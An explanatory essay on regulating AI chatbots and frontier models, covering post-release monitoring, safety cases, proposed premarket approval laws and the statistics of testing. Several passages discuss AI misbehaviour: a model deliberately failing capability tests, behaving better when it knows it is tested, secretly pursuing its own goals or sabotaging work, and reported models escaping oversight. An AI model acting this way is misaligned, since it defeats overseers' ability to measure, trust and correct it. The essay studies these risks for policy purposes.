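Monitoring works best for errors such as a wrong dose, but it can still miss them because the hospital may not know about the conversation and the developer may not know about the patient. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. The doctors could not see his conversation, so they asked ChatGPT a similar question, and its answer mentioned bromide. A regulator could help catch more such cases by having hospitals ask about chatbot use and giving them a way to send cases to the developer. A developer who learns of a bad answer can act quickly, as OpenAI did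 when it withdrew its overly flattering update in 2025. A regulator could therefore reasonably accept some uncertainty before release about errors of this kind, if each one harms few people.

Emotional dependence is much harder to monitor, because a user who talks to a chatbot for four hours a day may enjoy it and have no complaints. Developers can look for warning signs. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT made them worse off, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot.

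Large numbers of users do not solve this problem. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million regular users and 0.6% of them, roughly the rate that surveys find among American adults, would attempt suicide in a year without it. That is 60,000 attempts. If the chatbot raised that number by 5%, there would be 3,000 more, but nobody could tell from reports of individual cases which attempts were the additional ones. The developer could test for such an effect by withholding a feature, such as the chatbot's memory of past conversations, from a random group of users and following both groups for a year. This kind of monitoring is a controlled trial and needs the same care over consent and outcomes as any other.

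Withdrawing the product may also hurt people who have come to depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users objected so strongly that the company restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. A regulator concerned about dependence should therefore want evidence from a trial lasting several months before release, and continued monitoring afterward for slower effects.

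Monitoring cannot replace evidence gathered before release when the risk is a catastrophe, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of contributing to such an attack in its first year, and another has a 0.01% chance. A year without an attack is 99% likely with the more dangerous model and 99.99% likely with the safer one, so a clean record gives the regulator almost no evidence about which model it has approved. Reporting rules such as those in California's SB 53 can help others learn from an incident but can't undo it. If the developer has published the model's weights, it also cannot withdraw the copies people have downloaded.

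Developers can monitor for attempts, which are more common than attacks, and close the accounts of people who make them. This is worth doing, and a rise in attempts would be a useful warning. But the developer sees only the attempts its filters detect, and a skilled attacker may divide a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. Before release, the regulator would need to know how often the filters miss such questions and why the developer believes the remaining risk is low enough.

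## Requiring the developer to argue a safety case

In a safety case, the developer defines "safe", states which uses and conditions the claim covers, and gives its reasons and evidence for believing that the remaining risk is low enough. A reviewer then looks for flaws. The burden of proof is on the developer, as in device law.

The method is most useful where no standard test exists. The FDA can ask the maker of a scan reader to measure sensitivity and specificity, but nobody knows which tests would prove that a general chatbot will not help someone build a weapon. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that it is efficient to make developers work this out, because they know more about their systems than regulators do. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models.) A developer could draw on examinations, trials and monitoring, but it would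 have to explain why together they are enough. If 98% of test conversations went well, for example, the developer would still have to explain why those conversations resemble real ones and why 98% is sufficient.

This flexibility means regulators must use judgement when they review a safety case, so a weak case may pass, and outsiders will find it harder to check regulators' decisions than they would under a fixed rule. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases are preferable where the danger is high, good rules are hard to write, and only a few well-funded companies have to comply. Most of those conditions probably hold for frontier AI.

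### From reactors to automated vehicles

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Companies in other dangerous industries usually showed that a plant was safe by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in this approach, because a company could follow every rule without asking how its own plant might fail.

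One of those accidents was on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where explosions and fire killed 167 people in July 1988. A public inquiry recommended requiring offshore operators to submit safety cases, and Parliament did so through regulations in 1992. Regulators of nuclear sites, petrochemical installations and railways may also have to approve a safety case before they license a company to build or operate.

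The FDA has some experience with safety cases. After receiving tens of thousands of reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into patients' bodies, it issued guidance in 2014 recommending that makers submit a safety case with their applications. It could recommend the same for AI devices.

Automated vehicles are a closer comparison, because their software changes and they meet situations that nobody listed in advance. Newer rules for these vehicles require a safety case, control of software updates, and reports on how the vehicles perform on the road. A safety case can therefore include a change control plan and post-market surveillance, and the developer would explain how much each contributes to safety.

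### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim that the developer wants the reviewer to accept, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would invalidate one of these parts.

In the invented example below, a developer wants to release a chatbot without helping criminals break into computer networks. The example loosely follows *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body then called the AI Safety Institute.

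1. **Claim.** Releasing the model will not enable unskilled criminals to carry out break-ins that they could not manage without it.
2. **Argument.** Security experts worked out how a criminal might use the model and designed ten test tasks, each easier than a step in a real break-in. If the model cannot do the easier tasks, it cannot get a novice through the real ones.
3. **Evidence.** The model failed all 500 attempts, 50 at each task, although testers gave it specialist tools and extra training to bring out its abilities.
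4. **Defeaters.** Criminals may build better tools than the testers did. The model may have failed on purpose. Or a novice may need only a few useful hints, which the model can give even if it cannot finish a task alone.
5. **Response.** The developer pays an outside team to build better tools and repeats the tests. It also runs a trial in which novices attempt the tasks with and without the model. It looks for signs of deliberate failure, but it cannot rule this out and records it as a remaining doubt.

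An ordinary test report would contain the same 500 failures. In the safety case, the developer also writes down the assumption that a model which fails the easier tasks cannot help with real break-ins. A reviewer can then see that this assumption has less support than the test results and ask for the trial with novices.

Developers often draw safety cases as diagrams, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two common notations are Claims Arguments Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation. A diagram can expose a missing step in the reasoning, although it does not make the reasoning sound. Feakins and colleagues found a missing step in the real cyber template, where the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

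### How the method reached frontier AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to catastrophic risks from AI. Under this proposal, a developer first describes the whole system, including the people and software around the model, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model. Next, it divides the system into parts and assesses what each could do alone. Finally, it assesses what the parts could do in combination, such as whether a model and the program that monitors it might fail together even though each looks safe separately.

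AISI started a research programme on safety cases the same year. Its researchers write "sketches", which are best guesses at the argument for a particular system, and "templates", which developers can fill in for their own systems. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* (2025) that developers can use safety cases to show decision-makers that a system is safe and to support their published safety commitments. But Buhl, Hilton and colleagues acknowledge in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI. Among other things, nobody has settled how to word the main claim or how far test results generalise. A regulator that demanded a complete case today would therefore have to refuse every frontier model or accept an incomplete argument.

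### Cannot, could not get away with it, would not

Most safety cases for frontier AI rest on one or more of three arguments: the model is unable to cause the harm in question, safeguards would prevent it, or the model would not cause it even if it could. For much more powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument, in which people rely on the judgement of trustworthy AI advisers.

The simplest argument is that the model lacks dangerous abilities, which holds even if a criminal gets past its filters or steals it. AISI said in 2024 that capability tests were enough to rule out certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. But developers are trying to make their models more capable, and many useful abilities are also dangerous. For example, a model that can find security flaws for a company to fix can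 also help criminals find flaws to exploit.

Anthropic has already run into this difficulty. In February 2026, it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). By August, the company's best task-based tests of this ability had saturated, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Once models score near the top of a test, a developer can no longer use low scores as evidence that they lack the ability.

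A developer can then argue that filters, account checks and other safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm. It would normally hire a red team, a group of people who try to get past the safeguards. If the red team fails, the developer must also show that its members were as skilled and determined as real attackers. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse, and it revised its earlier assessment of that risk.

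The remaining argument is that the model is trustworthy. The developer tests its behaviour in many situations and argues that it will behave as well in use. This argument is the hardest to establish, because real use may include rare situations that the tests missed, and a model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely more on trustworthiness as models improved, but thought that strong versions of the argument would probably require fundamental research advances.

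Developers sometimes also argue that releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already available. This argument resembles the FDA's 510(k) route. It may be true of any single release, but if every company relies on it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

### What companies and laws require

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first public release. If the model has reached a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, the company writes a safety case. An internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company releases the model. The company may revise the safety case later if monitoring reveals a problem.

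A model below the critical capability levels does not need a safety case, so whether the company must write one depends heavily on tests meant to show that a model lacks those capabilities. These tests are getting harder to interpret. The company also reviews its own safety case. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

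Anthropic has moved towards regular reporting. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and began publishing risk reports, which assess catastrophic risk across all its deployed models. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, has been able to request an outside review of a report and approve the reviewers.

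In its 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because the company had disclosed alarming information it did not have to reveal. He added the condition that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which outsiders cannot check from the published version alone.

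The European Union comes closer to a legal duty to argue for safety. Under the safety chapter of its 2025 code of practice, a company that signs must send the EU's AI Office a report on each general-purpose model that poses systemic risk. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state its safety margins, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders contributed to the decision. These are the main elements of a safety case. But the company does not need the AI Office's approval before release, as it would under a process like the FDA's.

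California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating them. It is hard to fine a company for violating a framework if its commitments are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

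### What outside reviewers found

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Its researchers reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation to do so. They tested the model and concluded that it did not have both.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) praised DeepMind for publishing such an explicit argument but found serious gaps in it. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It had limited the case to "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide whether to release the model.

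They also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and neither required concealment. They are relevant even if Google DeepMind's case concerned deliberate sabotage, because a saboteur with the same access could make a harmful change that looked like an ordinary mistake.

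The test results themselves held up better. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. A medical examiner has to make the same inference from tests to real use. The safety case did not remove the need for that inference, but it helped the reviewers see where to look.

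Anthropic has given outside reviewers more access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, received unpublished material when it reviewed the company's claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The risk may still be very low, but a regulator that requires the developer to prove its case would have to send the report back. METR was more positive about a separate report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in places.

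These reviews show that outsiders can find important faults, but they take time. Barrett and colleagues had six reviewers who each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in all, and completed only one round of criticism. A regulator could use a larger, full-time team and start before the model is finished. Otherwise, the developer might release a successor before the review is over.

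### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which should have identified the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The safety case had become a paperwork exercise that gave the RAF false reassurance.

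AI developers could make the same mistake, particularly if they write the case after they have decided to release a model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that safety cases help researchers reason well, because someone assigned to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for evidence that it is not. He would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This answers the objection in principle, but a company with a launch date still has a strong reason to favour evidence that supports release.

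A better safeguard is to have people who gain nothing from the launch attack the case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) develops a version of the method in which reviewers search systematically for defeaters, or reasons the argument might be wrong. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, whose inventors meant them to replace safety cases. But Barrett and colleagues wrote three "counter-cases" against Google DeepMind's argument, and these helped them challenge its dependence on behavioural tests and human oversight. Regulators should require someone to write the opposing argument, whether they call it a risk case or a counter-case.

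Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise AI developers for using safety cases to justify a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, not because it didn't crash in tests. A developer worried about biological weapons could begin by removing dangerous material from the training data. It could then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add filters, and record the remaining risk and who had accepted it. If it starts writing the safety case only after training, it can no longer change the data easily.

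Google DeepMind's promise to update its safety cases after release addresses only part of this criticism, because it does not cover choices made before release. Barrett and colleagues similarly conclude in one of their counter-cases that safety-critical industries examine how a company works as well as testing its products. Evidence about process is less informative for AI than for aircraft, however, because aircraft engineers know in detail which design choices keep a wing attached, while AI developers often do not know which training choices will produce a safe model. A regulator should therefore ask for a record of hazards and decisions from before training, but should not accept it in place of tests on the finished model.

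Critics could also question how much confidence a long argument deserves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using a small, seven-component piece of the cyber template. If the claim needs every component to be true, and their errors are independent, confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each component. A reviewer would then need to be about 99.3% sure of each component to be 95% sure of the claim, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the claim falls to 48%. A full safety case might have 70 components, and 99.3% confidence in each would then give only 61%.

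Few judgements about future criminals or untested models warrant 99.3% confidence. The researchers tried having a panel of language models estimate the probabilities. This makes the process easier to repeat, but the estimates can still be wrong. The researchers found the numbers hard to justify, though producing them helped improve the argument.

A developer can strengthen a safety case by offering separate arguments for the same claim. If a reviewer is 90% sure that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and independently 90% sure that the safeguards would stop anyone from using it, the chance that both arguments are wrong is 1%. But if the same inexperienced team designed the capability tests and tried to break the safeguards, its blind spots could undermine both arguments, and the chance that both are wrong could be close to 10%. A regulator would learn more by asking the developer which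 single mistake could defeat all its arguments than by asking for an overall percentage.

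## Whether general models should need approval at all

Evidence matters most when a regulator can reject a product that lacks it. The FDA can do this for medical devices, but no American law requires developers to get approval before releasing a general conversational model. Since May 2026, politicians, campaigners and companies have publicly debated whether one should. They disagree about how dangerous the models are and whether requiring approval before release could work.

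### The case for approval

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told reporters that the administration was studying an executive order on AI models that create security vulnerabilities. Developers would release such models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) places the remark in the context of cyber risk from models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The comparison is loose because the FDA weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for the patients on the label, which is why it approves chemotherapy drugs that can kill. Hassett named no use or benefit against which to weigh a model's risks.

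Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already proposed in 2023 that companies should need a licence to develop sophisticated general-purpose models. The conditions listed by Blumenthal's office included testing before release and reporting harmful incidents. Others made similar proposals that year, including Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

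Supporters of approval argue that some harms are too large to correct afterwards and that companies should not set their own safety rules. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter, which asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits.

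Several drafts would go at least that far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on a fourth proposal, which Senate negotiators had not published. The fifth is the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model law released on 4 December by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

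| Proposal | Who would test the model | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block release |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
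| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Still in dispute in September | Power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in court |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Independent testers, before use or deployment | Outright bans on the most dangerous systems |

Only the MONITOR Act clearly resembles drug approval, in which a product stays off the market until the regulator agrees. A law that lets the government block a model may require the government to act first, in which case a developer can release the model if officials are slow or short of staff.

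### The case against an "FDA for AI"

Opponents of required approval include David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the online newsletter Out of Control, argues mainly that people die because of delays in approval. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and took years more to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. Officials take the blame when a drug does harm, but few people notice the patients who died waiting for a good one. The essay adds that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to reach the market, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months.

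Delay has also saved people. American families largely escaped thalidomide's birth defects because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for more evidence. Most of those 10 to 15 years are spent on research and trials. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) similarly argue in *An FDA for AI?* that the main burden of this kind of regulation is the required experiments, not the agency's decision. An AI regulator could therefore control much of the delay by choosing how much testing to require.

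A greater danger justifies a longer delay. Suppose a new model would be worth $2 billion a month more to its users than their current one, and that review might avert a disaster costing $1 trillion. A one-month review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. A twelve-month review would have to lower it by more than 2.4 points. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should reject even the one-month review, while someone who puts it at 5% should accept the twelve-month review if it removes about half the danger. Much of the public argument is about that probability, which neither side can measure.

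The essay also warns that start-ups, universities and open-source developers can't afford the lawyers and delays that large companies can. A threshold that covers only the most capable models would spare most small developers, though it would heavily burden a small company that built one of those models.

Its last objection is constitutional. If a model's output is speech, requiring approval before release may be a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing law and held that the censor must bear the burden of proof and obtain a prompt court decision. Drug approval, by contrast, puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Courts might treat a review of whether a model can break into computer networks differently from a review of films, since the reviewer would not be judging ideas. Even so, Congress would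 be wise to keep the approval criteria narrow and give applicants quick access to a court.

### What the government does now

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web, but the signed order is voluntary. It directs officials to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on releasing models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

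Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic said it could not enforce the ban without shutting the models down. Weeks later, after private talks with the White House, it restored public access to Fable with new safeguards. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" because a company that skips the voluntary tests now has reason to fear retaliation.

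Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Executive Order 14409 provides for tests but no veto. The export controls worked as a veto, but the department had published no test that the models had failed. Developers therefore face some of the burdens of approval without its main benefit, which is knowing what evidence a product needs for approval.

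An official confirmed that the administration had finished its framework for the voluntary reviews by 1 August but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Officials reportedly planned to exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system. No public version seems to have appeared since.

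On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and the leading developers set deadlines for four goals of their separate, nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

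California regulates AI developers without deciding whether they may release a model. Its SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest must publish a safety framework, and all must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York and Illinois have also based their laws on transparency, frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

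### What approval needs in order to work

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval workable for medicines, and they doubt that several of them hold for frontier AI. Their analysis suggests that approving a general model would require a defined product, a point at which to stop it, measurable harms and benefits, and a capable regulator.

Approval requires a defined product. A drug regulator approves a molecule, which stays the same in every pharmacy. A conversational product combines model weights with instructions, filters and connected tools, and other companies may build on the same weights. But Carpenter and Ezell note that the law partly creates its own categories, such as the "investigational new drug". Congress could likewise define the product as one set of weights with the safeguards its developer supplies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act moves toward this by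 requiring a report for each "new or substantially modified" frontier model, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026), though "substantially" would still need a definition.

This solution works less well for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. The regulator would have to judge those models as if they had no safeguards. The White House's planned exemption for lower-cost open models is hard to defend on safety grounds unless the exempted models fall well below the danger threshold.

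Approval requires a point at which regulators can stop a product. A company can hardly sell an unapproved drug at scale, because doctors and insurers will notice, and regulators know about a drug years before it goes on sale, when human trials begin. But an AI developer can train a model and use it inside the company without telling anyone. The coalition's letter cites models that escaped human oversight and broke into computer systems. Requiring approval only at public release would be too late to prevent such incidents.

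Advocates can answer this by requiring approval earlier. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally, with government evaluators observing on site. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may be more feasible in an industry with few firms, and Stan's summary of the Senate talks names only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies with the most advanced models. An American approval requirement still could not stop a foreign developer from posting model weights online.

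Approval depends on harms and benefits that someone can measure. Drug regulators know where to look for most dangers. For example, they expect many medicines to strain the liver and have established ways to measure the damage. Carpenter and Ezell say general models involve "Knightian uncertainty", in which nobody can list the possible harms or assign them probabilities. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensed private verifiers instead of government testing "because the tests don't exist yet".

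The best reply to the objection that the tests don't exist yet comes from the history of medicines. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. If a company can't sell a product without evidence, it will pay to produce some. Carpenter and Ezell agree that requiring approval makes firms test more than they otherwise would, and add that the FDA's standards developed alongside the science of trials. Missing tests are therefore a reason to start with a narrow approval requirement, covering a danger that testers can already probe, such as help with break-ins, rather than to wait.

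This reply is weaker on benefits. A drug trial measures improvement in one disease, but nobody has proposed a single measure of what a general model is good for. Most current proposals avoid the problem by focusing on catastrophic harm. A regulator limited to that question could refuse a model that might help build a weapon, but it couldn't judge whether millions of people were better off with the model than without it. Harms such as bad medical advice and emotional dependence would need other rules.

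Approval requires a capable and independent regulator, whose staff have the skill to challenge a developer's evidence and enough protection to refuse powerful companies or the president. Cato fears that an AI agency would punish politically disfavoured firms. Carpenter and Ezell's own account of why approval works gives reason to take this seriously. A drug company behaves well with the FDA because its future profits depend on the next approval, and an AI developer with a new model every few months would depend on its regulator even more. An agency can use that dependence to get honest evidence, or to extract favours if it is partisan.

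Cato opposes drug-style approval but concedes that a process set up by Congress, with public reasons for decisions and a right of appeal, would be better than the present one. Private verifiers could supply some of the missing expertise, but their independence would depend on who chose and paid them, and under the December accord developers are hiring their own auditors.

### Regulating uses, companies and harms instead

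Many people who reject approval still want regulation. One alternative is to regulate uses, so that medical regulators deal with diagnosis and financial regulators with credit decisions. Each regulator would then assess a defined task with its own evidence. Along these lines, a June 2026 House draft would have barred states from requiring tests before a model's release but let them regulate how people use AI, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Regulating uses can miss a general chatbot, however, because it has no declared use and so can fall outside every sector regulator's remit, as it generally falls outside the FDA's.

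A second alternative puts duties on the company as a whole. SB 53 does this through published frameworks, and the Senate draft would add a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. These duties continue through every update, so they suit changing models better than approval of a single version. But a company can follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model, and no one outside the company has to approve the release first.

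Under common-law liability, injured people sue and judges develop the standard of care case by case. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a draft statute, combines this liability with transparency for frontier developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability needs no list of harms in advance, which is an advantage with an open-ended system. Like monitoring, it works poorly for harms that nobody can trace to the product. It also deters less when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $300 billion could pay for less than a third of a $1 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it careful enough.

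None of this rules out approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that medicines face lawsuits, inspections and advertising rules as well as premarket review. Regulators should probably require approval only for the few models that might cause a catastrophe, because neither lawsuits nor monitoring can undo one, and rely on sector rules, company duties and liability for the rest. This would leave a general model's ordinary harms without a premarket check, a drawback that supporters of this approach should admit.

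### A standard that outsiders cannot read

Whichever models need review, developers have to know what evidence will satisfy the reviewer. The federal framework is unpublished. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release. Developers who haven't seen the framework cannot design a study to meet its standard, or tell early in training that a model is likely to cross the threshold for review.

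Keeping the approval standard secret also takes away most of the value of passing it. Outside reviewers found faults in Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety arguments because they could read them. Suppose the government clears one model in June and holds back a similar one in September. The second model may be more dangerous, officials may have tightened the threshold, or the company may have fallen out of favour. Nobody without access to the standard can tell which. After the June export controls, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to the Commerce Department asking for its "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*).

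The government has good reasons to keep the test questions classified. One is that a realistic hacking task might reveal an unpatched flaw. But medical boards publish what their exams cover while keeping the questions secret. The government could likewise publish which models it covers, which abilities it tests, what level of performance triggers action, what developers must submit and how they can appeal. Reviewers could then ask whether any affordable number of tests would detect the failures the threshold is meant to prevent.

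## Can testing show that serious failures are rare enough?

The answer depends on how rare the failures have to be. A few thousand test conversations can show that a chatbot seldom makes a particular mistake, but they are too few to rule out mistakes that occur once in millions of conversations, which a popular chatbot also has to avoid. Supporters of bounded products, examinations and trials rely heavily on tests before release. Many people support monitoring and safety cases because they believe such tests can never be large enough.

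### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a tester runs *n* independent conversations of the kind real users will have. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none fails, the tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

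(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to a service with a billion conversations a day and assumes that each test conversation costs five cents to run and grade. Both figures are illustrative, but the first is plausible. OpenAI had more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and would reach a billion conversations a day if each user averaged one.

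| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures at that rate | Cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 a day | $1,500 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 a day | $150,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 a day | $150 million |
| 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1 a year | $55 billion |

A developer could easily run the tests in the first two rows. A very large company could conceivably run those in the third, but the fourth is not feasible. To show that a product will fail less than once a year on average, the developer would need about three years' worth of conversations without a failure, whatever the size of the service.

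### Why the real number is higher

If one test fails, the developer needs 4.7 million tests instead of 3 million to rule out a failure rate of one in a million. Three failures raise the number to 7.8 million, and ten raise it to 17 million.

A good product may well fail the test. One that fails once in two million conversations, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million conversations without a failure. To have a 95% chance, its failure rate would need to be about 60 times lower than the limit. A regulator can make the test fairer by making it larger and allowing some failures. If the rule allows ten failures in 17 million conversations, the same product passes about 76% of the time, and the test guards just as well against approving a dangerous one.

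Similar test conversations provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. Suppose a developer writes 30,000 scenarios and has a language model paraphrase each one 100 times, giving 3 million tests. If the chatbot handles every paraphrase of a scenario equally well or badly, those tests provide only as much evidence as 30,000 would, and the developer can rule out only failure rates of one in 10,000 or higher. Real paraphrases would provide as much evidence as some number of independent tests between 30,000 and 3 million, so a regulator should ask how many different situations a test contains as well as how many conversations.

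If the grader catches only 80% of dangerous replies, the developer needs 3.75 million conversations with nothing flagged instead of 3 million. If the developer then retrains the model to fix a failure, the earlier clean conversations no longer count in full, because the retraining may have introduced a new fault.

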